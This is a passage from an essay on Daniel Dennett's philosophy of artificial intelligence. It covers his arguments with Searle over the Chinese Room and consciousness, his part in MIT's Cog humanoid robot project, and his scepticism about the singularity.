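Dennett applies the same reasoning to computers. Nearly all computers then were serial, doing one thing at a time, while a brain has millions of channels working at once. A serial computer can in principle compute whatever a parallel one can, but some tasks, such as recognising patterns and searching memory, would take it far too long. So a machine that could match a person would probably have to be massively parallel.

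A machine as fast as the brain might still be electronic. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. The cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 100,000 in thirty-five years, so affordable machines of that speed might be a few decades away. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronics could reach that speed but thought optical computing might.

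Dennett admitted that his next step was highly speculative. If molecules inside each neuron do some of the brain's information processing, then each neuron is a tiny computer, and a microchip simulating it might not keep up, because the chip's parts are much bigger than molecules. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him this couldn't work, since a signal from a single molecule would have to spread and grow before it could affect the neuron's firing, which would use up all the time saved. Dennett conceded that the argument was "inconclusive at best". But he still thought brains might turn out to be like the weather, which the supercomputers of the time could not simulate both accurately and quickly enough to produce a useful forecast.

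This also gives Dennett an answer to Searle's beer-can example. Two machines could run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. They would compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett is willing to say that the fast machine is literally a mind and the slow one isn't. He says the strong AI thesis is only that a suitably programmed computer, whatever it is made of, has a mind if it is fast enough to run a body. Searle could reply, much as he had about the robot, that this is no longer the thesis he attacked, since it requires more than a program. But Dennett's version is more plausible, and the Chinese Room doesn't refute it unless we already accept that a fast, well-connected program has only syntax.

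Dennett said that if he ever saw something as clever as C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, moving around in the real world, he would bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling it, either locally or remotely.

Computers have since passed Sejnowski's figure. Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, exceeded 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second in 2008, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge, exceeded 10<sup>18</sup> in 2022. Both used silicon processors. This weakens one argument for (D), but speed alone does not refute (D), because a fast enough computer also needs the right program. An operation in a supercomputer also differs from an operation in a brain, and if neurons do compute with molecules, Sejnowski's estimate could be too low by orders of magnitude. Language models are more direct evidence against (D), since GPT-4.5 could hold a typed conversation well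 enough for most judges to take it for the human. A chatbot does not lose Dennett his bet, because C-3PO can also see and walk, but the bet now looks much less safe than it did in 1987.

Dennett considers Searle's claim (S) incoherent because it depends on a causal power that makes no difference anyone but its possessor could ever observe. Searle conceded that silicon chips might reproduce all of a brain's behaviour in real time, which is more than Dennett was prepared to grant, but he doubted whether the chips would thereby produce a mind. He called this an empirical question, yet the only evidence he allowed was each person's experience of his own mind. If surgeons opened your head and found chips, you would know that chips can produce intentionality, but nobody else would. Dennett asks how Searle can then know that all human brains produce it. Perhaps the brains of left-handed people only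 imitate the ones that do, and asking left-handers would not help.

### Coins, robots and genes

In the same essay, Dennett answers Searle's challenge to say which premises he rejects by rejecting all three. He disputes the premise that programs are purely formal, arguing that a string of marks isn't a program until some machine's language determines what its instructions do. Lawyers were then arguing over whether two programs that do the same things with different code count as the same program. If a program's identity depends partly on what it does, the program is not purely formal.

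Dennett accepts that syntax doesn't produce semantics in a program that isn't running. But he says that a program running on a fast enough machine has derived intentionality, and that there is no other kind. He therefore denies that minds have contents in Searle's sense, which requires original intentionality, that is, meaning that belongs to a thing in its own right.

Most of this depends on an argument in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988; first published in 1987). Its main example is a vending machine with a device that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a certain state, Q. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake. Then someone ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as an American quarter. The device works exactly as before, but Q now means that it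 has received a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Only the purposes of the people who use the device determine what Q means and when it is mistaken.

Searle could accept all of this. He held that whatever meaning a programmed computer's symbols have comes from the people who program and use it. Dennett thought that our own meanings are derived too. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate until then. To protect his capsule, he builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans in situations he can't foresee. The robot may become very sophisticated and even pursue goals he never intended, but if it runs on a program, on Searle's view its intentionality still derives from the man who built it to serve his own ends. Dennett then argues that we are in the same position, because we are, in Richard Dawkins's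 phrase, "survival machines" for our genes. If the robot's meanings are only derived, ours are too, and they derive from natural selection.

Dennett accepted that, on his view, there is sometimes no fact about what a person means. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, they are wrong only if "glug" means methane rather than a wider class of gases, and there may be nothing in their history or habits that settles which it means.

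Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalls being dumbfounded that many philosophers dismissed the claim about survival machines as too radical, when the biology was not controversial. But one can accept the biology and still doubt the philosophy. Unlike the robot's builder, natural selection has no purposes in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear what our thoughts could derive their meaning from. Dennett answered that the intentionality of natural selection is just as real as ours, only harder to see because it works so slowly and on such a large scale. That sounds less strange given his view that the intentional stance can be correct wherever it reveals a real pattern, but someone who rejects that view has little reason to accept the answer. The word "derived" is also a problem, because if nothing has original intentionality, calling ours derived no longer contrasts it with anything.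 The argument works better as a challenge to the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Searle needs some reason to think that evolution can build a thing with meanings of its own but an engineer with a program can't.

### The argument moves to consciousness

Dennett ended "Fast Thinking" by suggesting that Searle's real subject was consciousness. Searle had said a successful robot might be a "total zombie", acting like a person but having no inner experience. Dennett thought this worry persuaded people far more than anything about syntax. In 1991 he published his own theory of consciousness, the multiple drafts model, in *Consciousness Explained*. Searle attacked the book in November 1995, and the two argued again in the December letters pages of The New York Review of Books.

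Searle charged that "Dennett denies the existence of consciousness." He had asked readers to pinch their forearms. The pain, he argued, has a certain feel and exists only for the person who has it, and a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain such feelings. Searle thought Dennett had kept the word "consciousness" but redefined it to cover only what an outside observer can study. Dennett replied that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found an intuition about it that seemed obvious and showed that it was false. His candidate was the conviction that pain has an intrinsic feeling beyond what causes it and how it disposes us to react.

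Dennett also complained that Searle had been repeating the Chinese Room for fifteen years without answering his critics. Searle listed dozens of replies, then reread "Fast Thinking" and found it unimpressive. He said that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese even unconsciously, so the argument had never been about *conscious* understanding. He also thought Dennett had assumed that whatever behaves as if it had a mind must have one, which the Chinese Room is meant to challenge. Finally, he said Dennett had ignored his newer argument that even syntax is not part of a computer's physics. On this view, a machine manipulates symbols only because somebody interprets its physical states that way, so nobody could discover that the brain is, in itself, a computer.

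Searle's case for the reality of experience depends on the principle that with consciousness there is no gap between appearance and reality. If it consciously seems to me that I am in pain, then I am. This is hard to deny, but it establishes less than he wanted. People can be certain that they are in pain and still be wrong about what pain is, which was the subject of Dennett's claim. We also can't use the principle to determine which other things are conscious, since it applies to each person only in his own case.

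Dennett's case depends on the opposite principle, that whatever a mind does must leave some trace that others could find. He counted anything other people could observe as "behaviour", including events in the gut or in a cell's RNA. Searle could agree that the brain's causal powers leave physical traces, since he thought the powers were physical. But he never explained which traces would show that a silicon brain had the same powers, and without that, no experiment can answer his empirical question. Dennett avoids this difficulty by saying that once we know everything such a brain does, inside and out, there is nothing further to find out. For anyone who thinks the pinch reveals something further, this assumes what he needed to prove.

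## What did Dennett do on the Cog robot project, and what came of it?

Dennett had long told philosophers that they could learn about the mind by trying to build one, and in 1993 he began helping a group at MIT to do so. Its leader, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was known for robots modelled on insects, and had argued that no one could hope to build human intelligence without understanding insect intelligence. Bryson, who was formally on the project as a graduate student from 1993 to 1995, recalls that Brooks originally planned to work up from insects to an iguana, then a cat, and then possibly a human. Dennett had suggested something similar in a short 1978 commentary, "Why Not the Whole Iguana?", which proposed that AI researchers model a whole simple animal instead of a small part of human thought.

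Brooks skipped the iguana and the cat and went straight to human intelligence. By Bryson's account, he decided during a sabbatical in 1992 that he had only one major fight left in him, though he made the task easier by aiming for a two-year-old. Brooks and Stein's funding proposal, *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), gave a more technical reason, which was that parallel computers had improved so much that they could plausibly run a humanoid at human speed for the first time. When the philosopher Andy Clark asked about the change of plan in the discussion printed with *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett, 1994), Dennett answered that insect minds "are not very interesting" and that the team was now exploring the space between the insect and the adult human.

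### The theory the team hoped to test

Brooks probably wanted Dennett for his theory of consciousness, since the proposal includes a plan to develop the theory until the team could implement it on a robot. On Dennett's *multiple drafts model*, many processes work on incoming information at once, revising and competing with one another. Whatever gains enough influence over memory, speech and action counts as conscious, without having to reach a particular stage of processing first. Dennett denied that the brain has a place where it assembles what the senses deliver and presents the finished product to consciousness, though many people imagine one.

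One of his main examples was an illusion. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a moment later a green spot flashes a little to one side. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green on the way. But the brain has no information about the green until the second flash, so it must add the change of colour afterwards. Perhaps it delays the whole experience until it has both flashes, or perhaps people first experience two separate spots and then immediately misremember them. Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that no evidence from inside or outside the person could distinguish these two explanations, and that there is no fact about which is true. There would have to be such a fact only if experiences became conscious at an exact moment and place.

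Brooks's robots had a similar structure, with many simple modules that could affect one another only in restricted ways and no central model of the world. Bryson thought she and Dennett were approaching the same problem from different directions. He wanted to explain why conscious experience is so inconsistent, and the roboticists wanted to know how a collection of inconsistent modules could produce orderly behaviour. Dennett was also giving talks at the time about how little we take in. We seem to be aware of a whole room in detail, yet can overlook keys lying in the middle of the table. He held that we perceive in full only what we attend to, and that the brain doesn't fill in the rest.

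Brooks and Stein turned this into an experiment. Some humanoids would act continuously on what they sensed, as Dennett's model suggested, and others would build an elaborate model of their surroundings before acting. The team expected the first kind to behave more like people. That result would have been evidence about how human perception works, but it would not have shown that either kind was conscious.

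### A robot with a childhood

In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, a talk for a symposium in Kyoto, Dennett (1994) described the robot in nearly the same words as in the Royal Society paper. Cog was the size of an adult, with a torso fixed to a stand, two long arms and no legs. A photograph in the Royal Society paper shows it before the team had attached the arms. Each eye had one camera for fine detail and another for a wide view, and could jump to a new target about three times a second, compared with four or five for a person. Four microphones served as ears. The brain was 64 processors running in parallel, each roughly a Macintosh II with one megabyte of memory. Dennett admitted this was tiny. He said that if the team had underestimated the computing power it needed by even a factor of ten, the whole project would be "forlorn".

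Despite its size, Cog would start as an infant. The designers would give it a few innate features, such as an alarm system to stop it from punching itself in the eye and a tendency to notice faces. It would try to keep its "mother" in view, and the team was considering several graduate students for that role. It would have to learn most other things, including some language, and Dennett hoped that visitors would spend hours teaching it. They would do so only if they could recognise what it wanted, so the team planned to make its likes and fears as human as possible. The designers could then build whatever one Cog learned into the next, a shortcut that biological evolution doesn't have.

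The long infancy was also meant to save work. Dennett thought anything able to deal with people on human terms needed millions of separate facts about the world. He saw two ways to supply them. Programmers could enter them by hand, as Douglas Lenat's CYC project was doing, or the machine could learn them by acting in the real world. The Cog team was trying the second. The systems that now converse best are language models, which learned most of what they know from text rather than from hand-entered facts or from acting in the world with a body.

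Some AI researchers thought a body wasn't worth the trouble. Marvin Minsky, for example, considered robotics a software problem and would have preferred a simulation. Dennett conceded that economists don't need to build a robotic Wall Street. He favored a real robot because people who simulate the world tend to leave out the hardest problems, not because he thought a body supplied some special ingredient of consciousness. For example, Cog's eyes would drift out of alignment with wear, so its software would have to tolerate errors, and he expected such software to be useful for other tasks. The team had also installed three large red emergency buttons, and then found that it was unclear what the buttons should do, because simply cutting the power would make Cog's arms crash down on whatever was below.

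### Four reasons why it might be impossible

Dennett began both papers with four reasons for thinking that nobody could make a conscious robot. The oldest is that consciousness requires an immaterial mind. He answered that the Greek philosopher Thales believed magnetic stone had a soul, and life and reproduction once seemed miraculous, but ordinary science now explains magnetism, life and reproduction. He asked why the brain should be the only complex physical object in contact with another realm. Science's past successes are a good reason to look for a physical explanation of consciousness, but they don't guarantee that there is one.

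Someone who accepts that the mind is physical may still hold that only organic matter can be conscious. Dennett allowed that this might be true for the dull reason he had explored in "Fast Thinking", that nothing else may be as fast and compact. If so, engineers could use organic parts. Brooks was already worried that the noise of Cog's motors would interfere with its hearing, and artificial muscles would be quieter. Dennett said that only someone who thought of robot-building as a sport with official rules would call it cheating to make those muscles from organic polymers.

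Another objection is that robots are manufactured and only something natural can be conscious. Dennett called this *origin chauvinism*, the view that a thing's origin alone can make it better or worse than a perfect copy. A perfect imitation of a fine wine is just as good to drink, even if the law rightly forbids the maker to use the label. An atom-for-atom copy of you might have no right to your belongings, but Dennett thought it preposterous to deny that it would be conscious. He compared the denial to racist beliefs about "blood". He also called the copy a "counterfeit" of you, a word he later used for fake people generated by AI.

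The argument is convincing for perfect copies, but Cog would not be a copy of anyone. Its materials, structure and most of its abilities would differ from ours, and any of these differences might matter even if its origin doesn't. Dennett himself thought origin might matter in practice. In principle, animators could have made *Schindler's List* one pixel at a time, but filming actors was far easier. Similarly, letting a robot grow up might be far easier than designing a conscious adult from scratch.

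The remaining reason for scepticism is complexity. A person has trillions of parts, counting large molecules, and a single cell contains machinery beyond anything engineers can make. If consciousness needed all of it, building one robot would use up the world's scientific and engineering resources for millennia. Dennett thought this the most defensible reason but "scientifically boring", since it would mean that consciousness was nothing special. He also doubted that it was true. Artificial heart valves are much simpler than natural ones and work very well. If a crude artificial eye is possible, he saw no reason why an artificial optic nerve, and then artificial parts of the brain, should not be. The result might be a crude, second-rate consciousness, but the robot-makers would still have succeeded.

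The comparison with heart valves assumes a good deal, however, because surgeons can check a simpler valve against what they know a valve has to do. Nobody has a comparable list of what a brain must do to be conscious. Dennett's functionalism implies that such a list exists and that a machine could in principle do everything on it, but Searle denied this.

### Can a planned robot shift the burden of proof?

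Dennett then used Cog to answer two philosophical objections to AI. The first was the *symbol grounding* problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had described in 1990. A program's symbol for milk or Chicago seems to be about milk or Chicago only because a programmer intended it to be. Dennett had long thought this objection weak. He now argued that it would not even arise for Cog, because Cog's symbols would become connected to the world through its own senses and actions, as a child's do. If Cog ever mentioned Chicago, we could ask whether it knew what it was talking about, just as we would ask about a small child.

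At the Royal Society, someone asked whether observers could identify these symbols. Dennett said they certainly could, by watching a data structure inside Cog follow a face around the room. Brooks and Stein were more cautious. If a wire in a robot carries a voltage whenever something red is in view, an observer may say that the voltage represents red, but they warned that this does not explain what the robot itself believes. They expected symbols that meant something to the robot to come later, with the help of language. So tracking a face would connect Cog to the world in a way that a program like Schank's was not, but Cog would need much more to grasp a word as a child does.

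The second objection came from the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that nothing could matter to a traditional AI program. Dennett replied that Cog's designers were making it as responsible as they could for its own welfare. It would have built-in preferences, and events would "please" or "bother" it depending on whether they furthered or frustrated those preferences. He accepted that this might be "cartoon pleasure and pain", but said that the same might be true of a clam or a housefly. He thought that Cog shifted most or all of the burden of proof onto sceptics, because the reasons for saying that things matter to it were "exactly parallel" to our reasons for saying so about people and animals.

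This claims too much. Some of our reasons for thinking that things matter to animals, such as common ancestry and similar nerves, would not apply to Cog. The designers also meant to give Cog wants that untrained visitors would recognise and respond to. MIT News' *Can a robot teach us how people learn?* (1994) quotes Brooks as saying he would know they had succeeded "when the graduate students feel bad about switching off the robot." A reaction that engineers set out to produce is weaker evidence that anything matters to the machine.

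The robot Dennett described also didn't exist yet. He was saying what Cog would have, and he acknowledged that he was using it as an aid to thought experiments. He was right to ask sceptics for an argument against every possible robot, and a description is enough to show that they need one, but it can't show that a particular robot does anything they have to explain. Dennett had himself argued for preferring real programs to thought experiments, and by that standard someone had to build Cog before it could count for much.

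He did predict that if Cog ever came to hold solid conversations, it would rival its designers' monitors as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling, and why. The team could record everything that happened in its processors, but if Cog kept redesigning itself, those records might soon be as hard to read as a brain scan. If the designers made it report "green" in a certain state, and after some learning it said "green" in a slightly different state, they would no longer be sure what it meant by the word. Its own statements might then be their best guide.

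### Pain, and a theory that nobody tested

Dennett mostly brought ideas and people to the project. Bryson remembers him as enthusiastic but careful about recommending papers to students, because he had found that they would stop programming to read them, and they only did interesting work when they were programming. In the first year he brought Nikola Grahek, a pain specialist visiting him at Tufts, to several of the group's meetings, and arranged for him to give a seminar on how pain works and why it is important. Brooks asked the students whether Cog would need something like pain, if only to protect itself. None of them took up the problem. Bryson suggests that they may have associated pain with suffering and evil, or thought it implausible that a machine could feel pain and even less plausible that they could prove it in a dissertation.

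Years later, she read Dennett's 1978 essay "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" and wished she had known it then. Dennett reviewed what scientists knew about pain and anaesthetics, and argued that our ordinary beliefs about pain contradict each other. For example, people on certain drugs report that they are in pain but don't mind it. He concluded that no robot could satisfy all our intuitions about pain, but that the reason might be "the irredeemable incoherency in our ordinary concept of pain" and not, as the title suggests, a flaw in computers. If so, a sceptic can't dismiss a robot's pain just because it conflicts with some intuition. But it is equally hard to see how Cog's resemblance to us in a few respects could show that it feels pain.

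According to Bryson, the proposal had included a timetable with "multiple-drafts emergence" due by 1996. She explains that the team gave dates because the funding agency required them, and dropped them from the journal version. The agency still rejected the proposal. Bryson wrote in 2006 that the project had never come close to testing Dennett's ideas as the team had hoped.

Part of the difficulty was technical. In Brooks's original design, each module could store only which of a few preset states it was in. But perception turned out to require a lot of stored knowledge, and a two-year-old is still forming basic categories, so it must store a lot of experience before it can sort it. Bryson came to suspect that a skilled adult was more like one of Brooks's robots than a two-year-old was. The team had chosen a child to make the problem easier, but in this respect the choice probably made it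 harder.

By 1999, according to MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*, Cog could reach for something it saw, follow a moving object with its eyes, and nod or shake its head in imitation of a researcher. When the team gave it a new head, the same software relearned how to aim the eyes. Its arms gave way when they hit something, which made them much safer than ordinary robot arms. In *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues*, Brooks (2005) reported to DARPA, the US defence research agency, that Cog had since learned to pick out its own arm by moving it and seeing what moved at the same time, and to find the edges of an object by tapping it. It could also play a drum. These were advances in robotics, but the aim was now to let soldiers instruct robots naturally, and none of the results concern consciousness.

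In 2001–02 Cog acquired a "simulated pain model". When a joint in its torso came close to its limit, the model modified a reflex so that the robot would not damage itself. This was close to the protective alarm that Dennett had described, and it tests his argument more fairly than the plan did. The mechanism protects the robot and changes how it behaves, but a thermostat that adjusted its own settings after overheating would also protect itself and change its behaviour. A sceptic could reasonably ask for more before accepting any burden of proof. Dennett's prediction about conversation was never tested, because Cog did not learn to converse.

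Most accounts say the project ended in 2003, but Brooks's report lists some work on Cog up to July 2004. The robot is now at the MIT Museum. Nobody ran the experiment that Brooks and Stein had proposed, so Cog's failure to produce multiple drafts is not evidence against Dennett's theory. The failure does show that building a child's mind required much more work than the timetable had allowed for.

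### Too expensive, and not the main danger

Dennett had never promised a conscious robot. In the Kyoto paper he wrote that conscious robots "probably will always simply cost too much to make", just as nobody will ever assemble a gall bladder atom by atom. In the more guarded Royal Society version, he thought it unlikely that anyone would make a robot conscious "in just the way we human beings are", and mentioned cost only as an example of a trivial reason. Both forecasts fit his bet that an organic brain would control any real C-3PO.

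The cost argument is in some tension with the rest of the paper. If simple parts can replace complicated ones, as Dennett said in his reply about complexity, a crude conscious robot might not be so expensive. He also knew from his work on "Fast Thinking" how quickly computing was getting cheaper. He therefore needed more support for the word "always" than he gave.

By 2012 Dennett was writing about machines far more capable than people. In a 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that we should take seriously the *singularity*, a runaway process in which intelligent machines design ever more intelligent ones until they far surpass us. Chalmers expected human-level AI within centuries unless something prevented it, and much greater intelligence within decades after that. In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) praised the article's clarity and called it "a cunningly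 devised intellectual trap".

In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted Dennett among the mild sceptics, who played down the singularity without quite saying that it wouldn't happen. He found only one concrete objection in Dennett's piece, that any measure of intelligence we devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something we care about, so the conclusion would still matter enormously. Dennett also thought our dependence on the Internet deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that the singularity could be important even if another topic was more important. He thought that if there was even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

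Dennett was blunter in January 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors about machines that think. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) compared the Singularity to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a thrilling ending in which robots rule us. He granted that it was possible in principle but thought the alarm distracted people from a danger close at hand, that we would hand control to machines that don't think at all. Each step would be sensible. For example, once a program diagnoses illness more reliably than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. But people would overestimate how much such programs understood, as he had warned since the 1980s, and would lose the skills to manage without them. He wrote that an Internet failure could destroy society in a few days.

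He also noted that the recent breakthroughs in AI had come largely from turning away from human thought and using computers to find patterns in huge amounts of data, which was nearly the opposite of the approach he had backed with Cog. He described the resulting systems as mindless, and thought they were powerful because they lacked the worries, loyalties and distractions of a human mind. But we can't infer from this how capable such systems could become, because a machine would not need to be conscious, or to resemble a person, to design a better machine. The essay therefore gives us something else to worry about, but hardly any reason to think the singularity unlikely.
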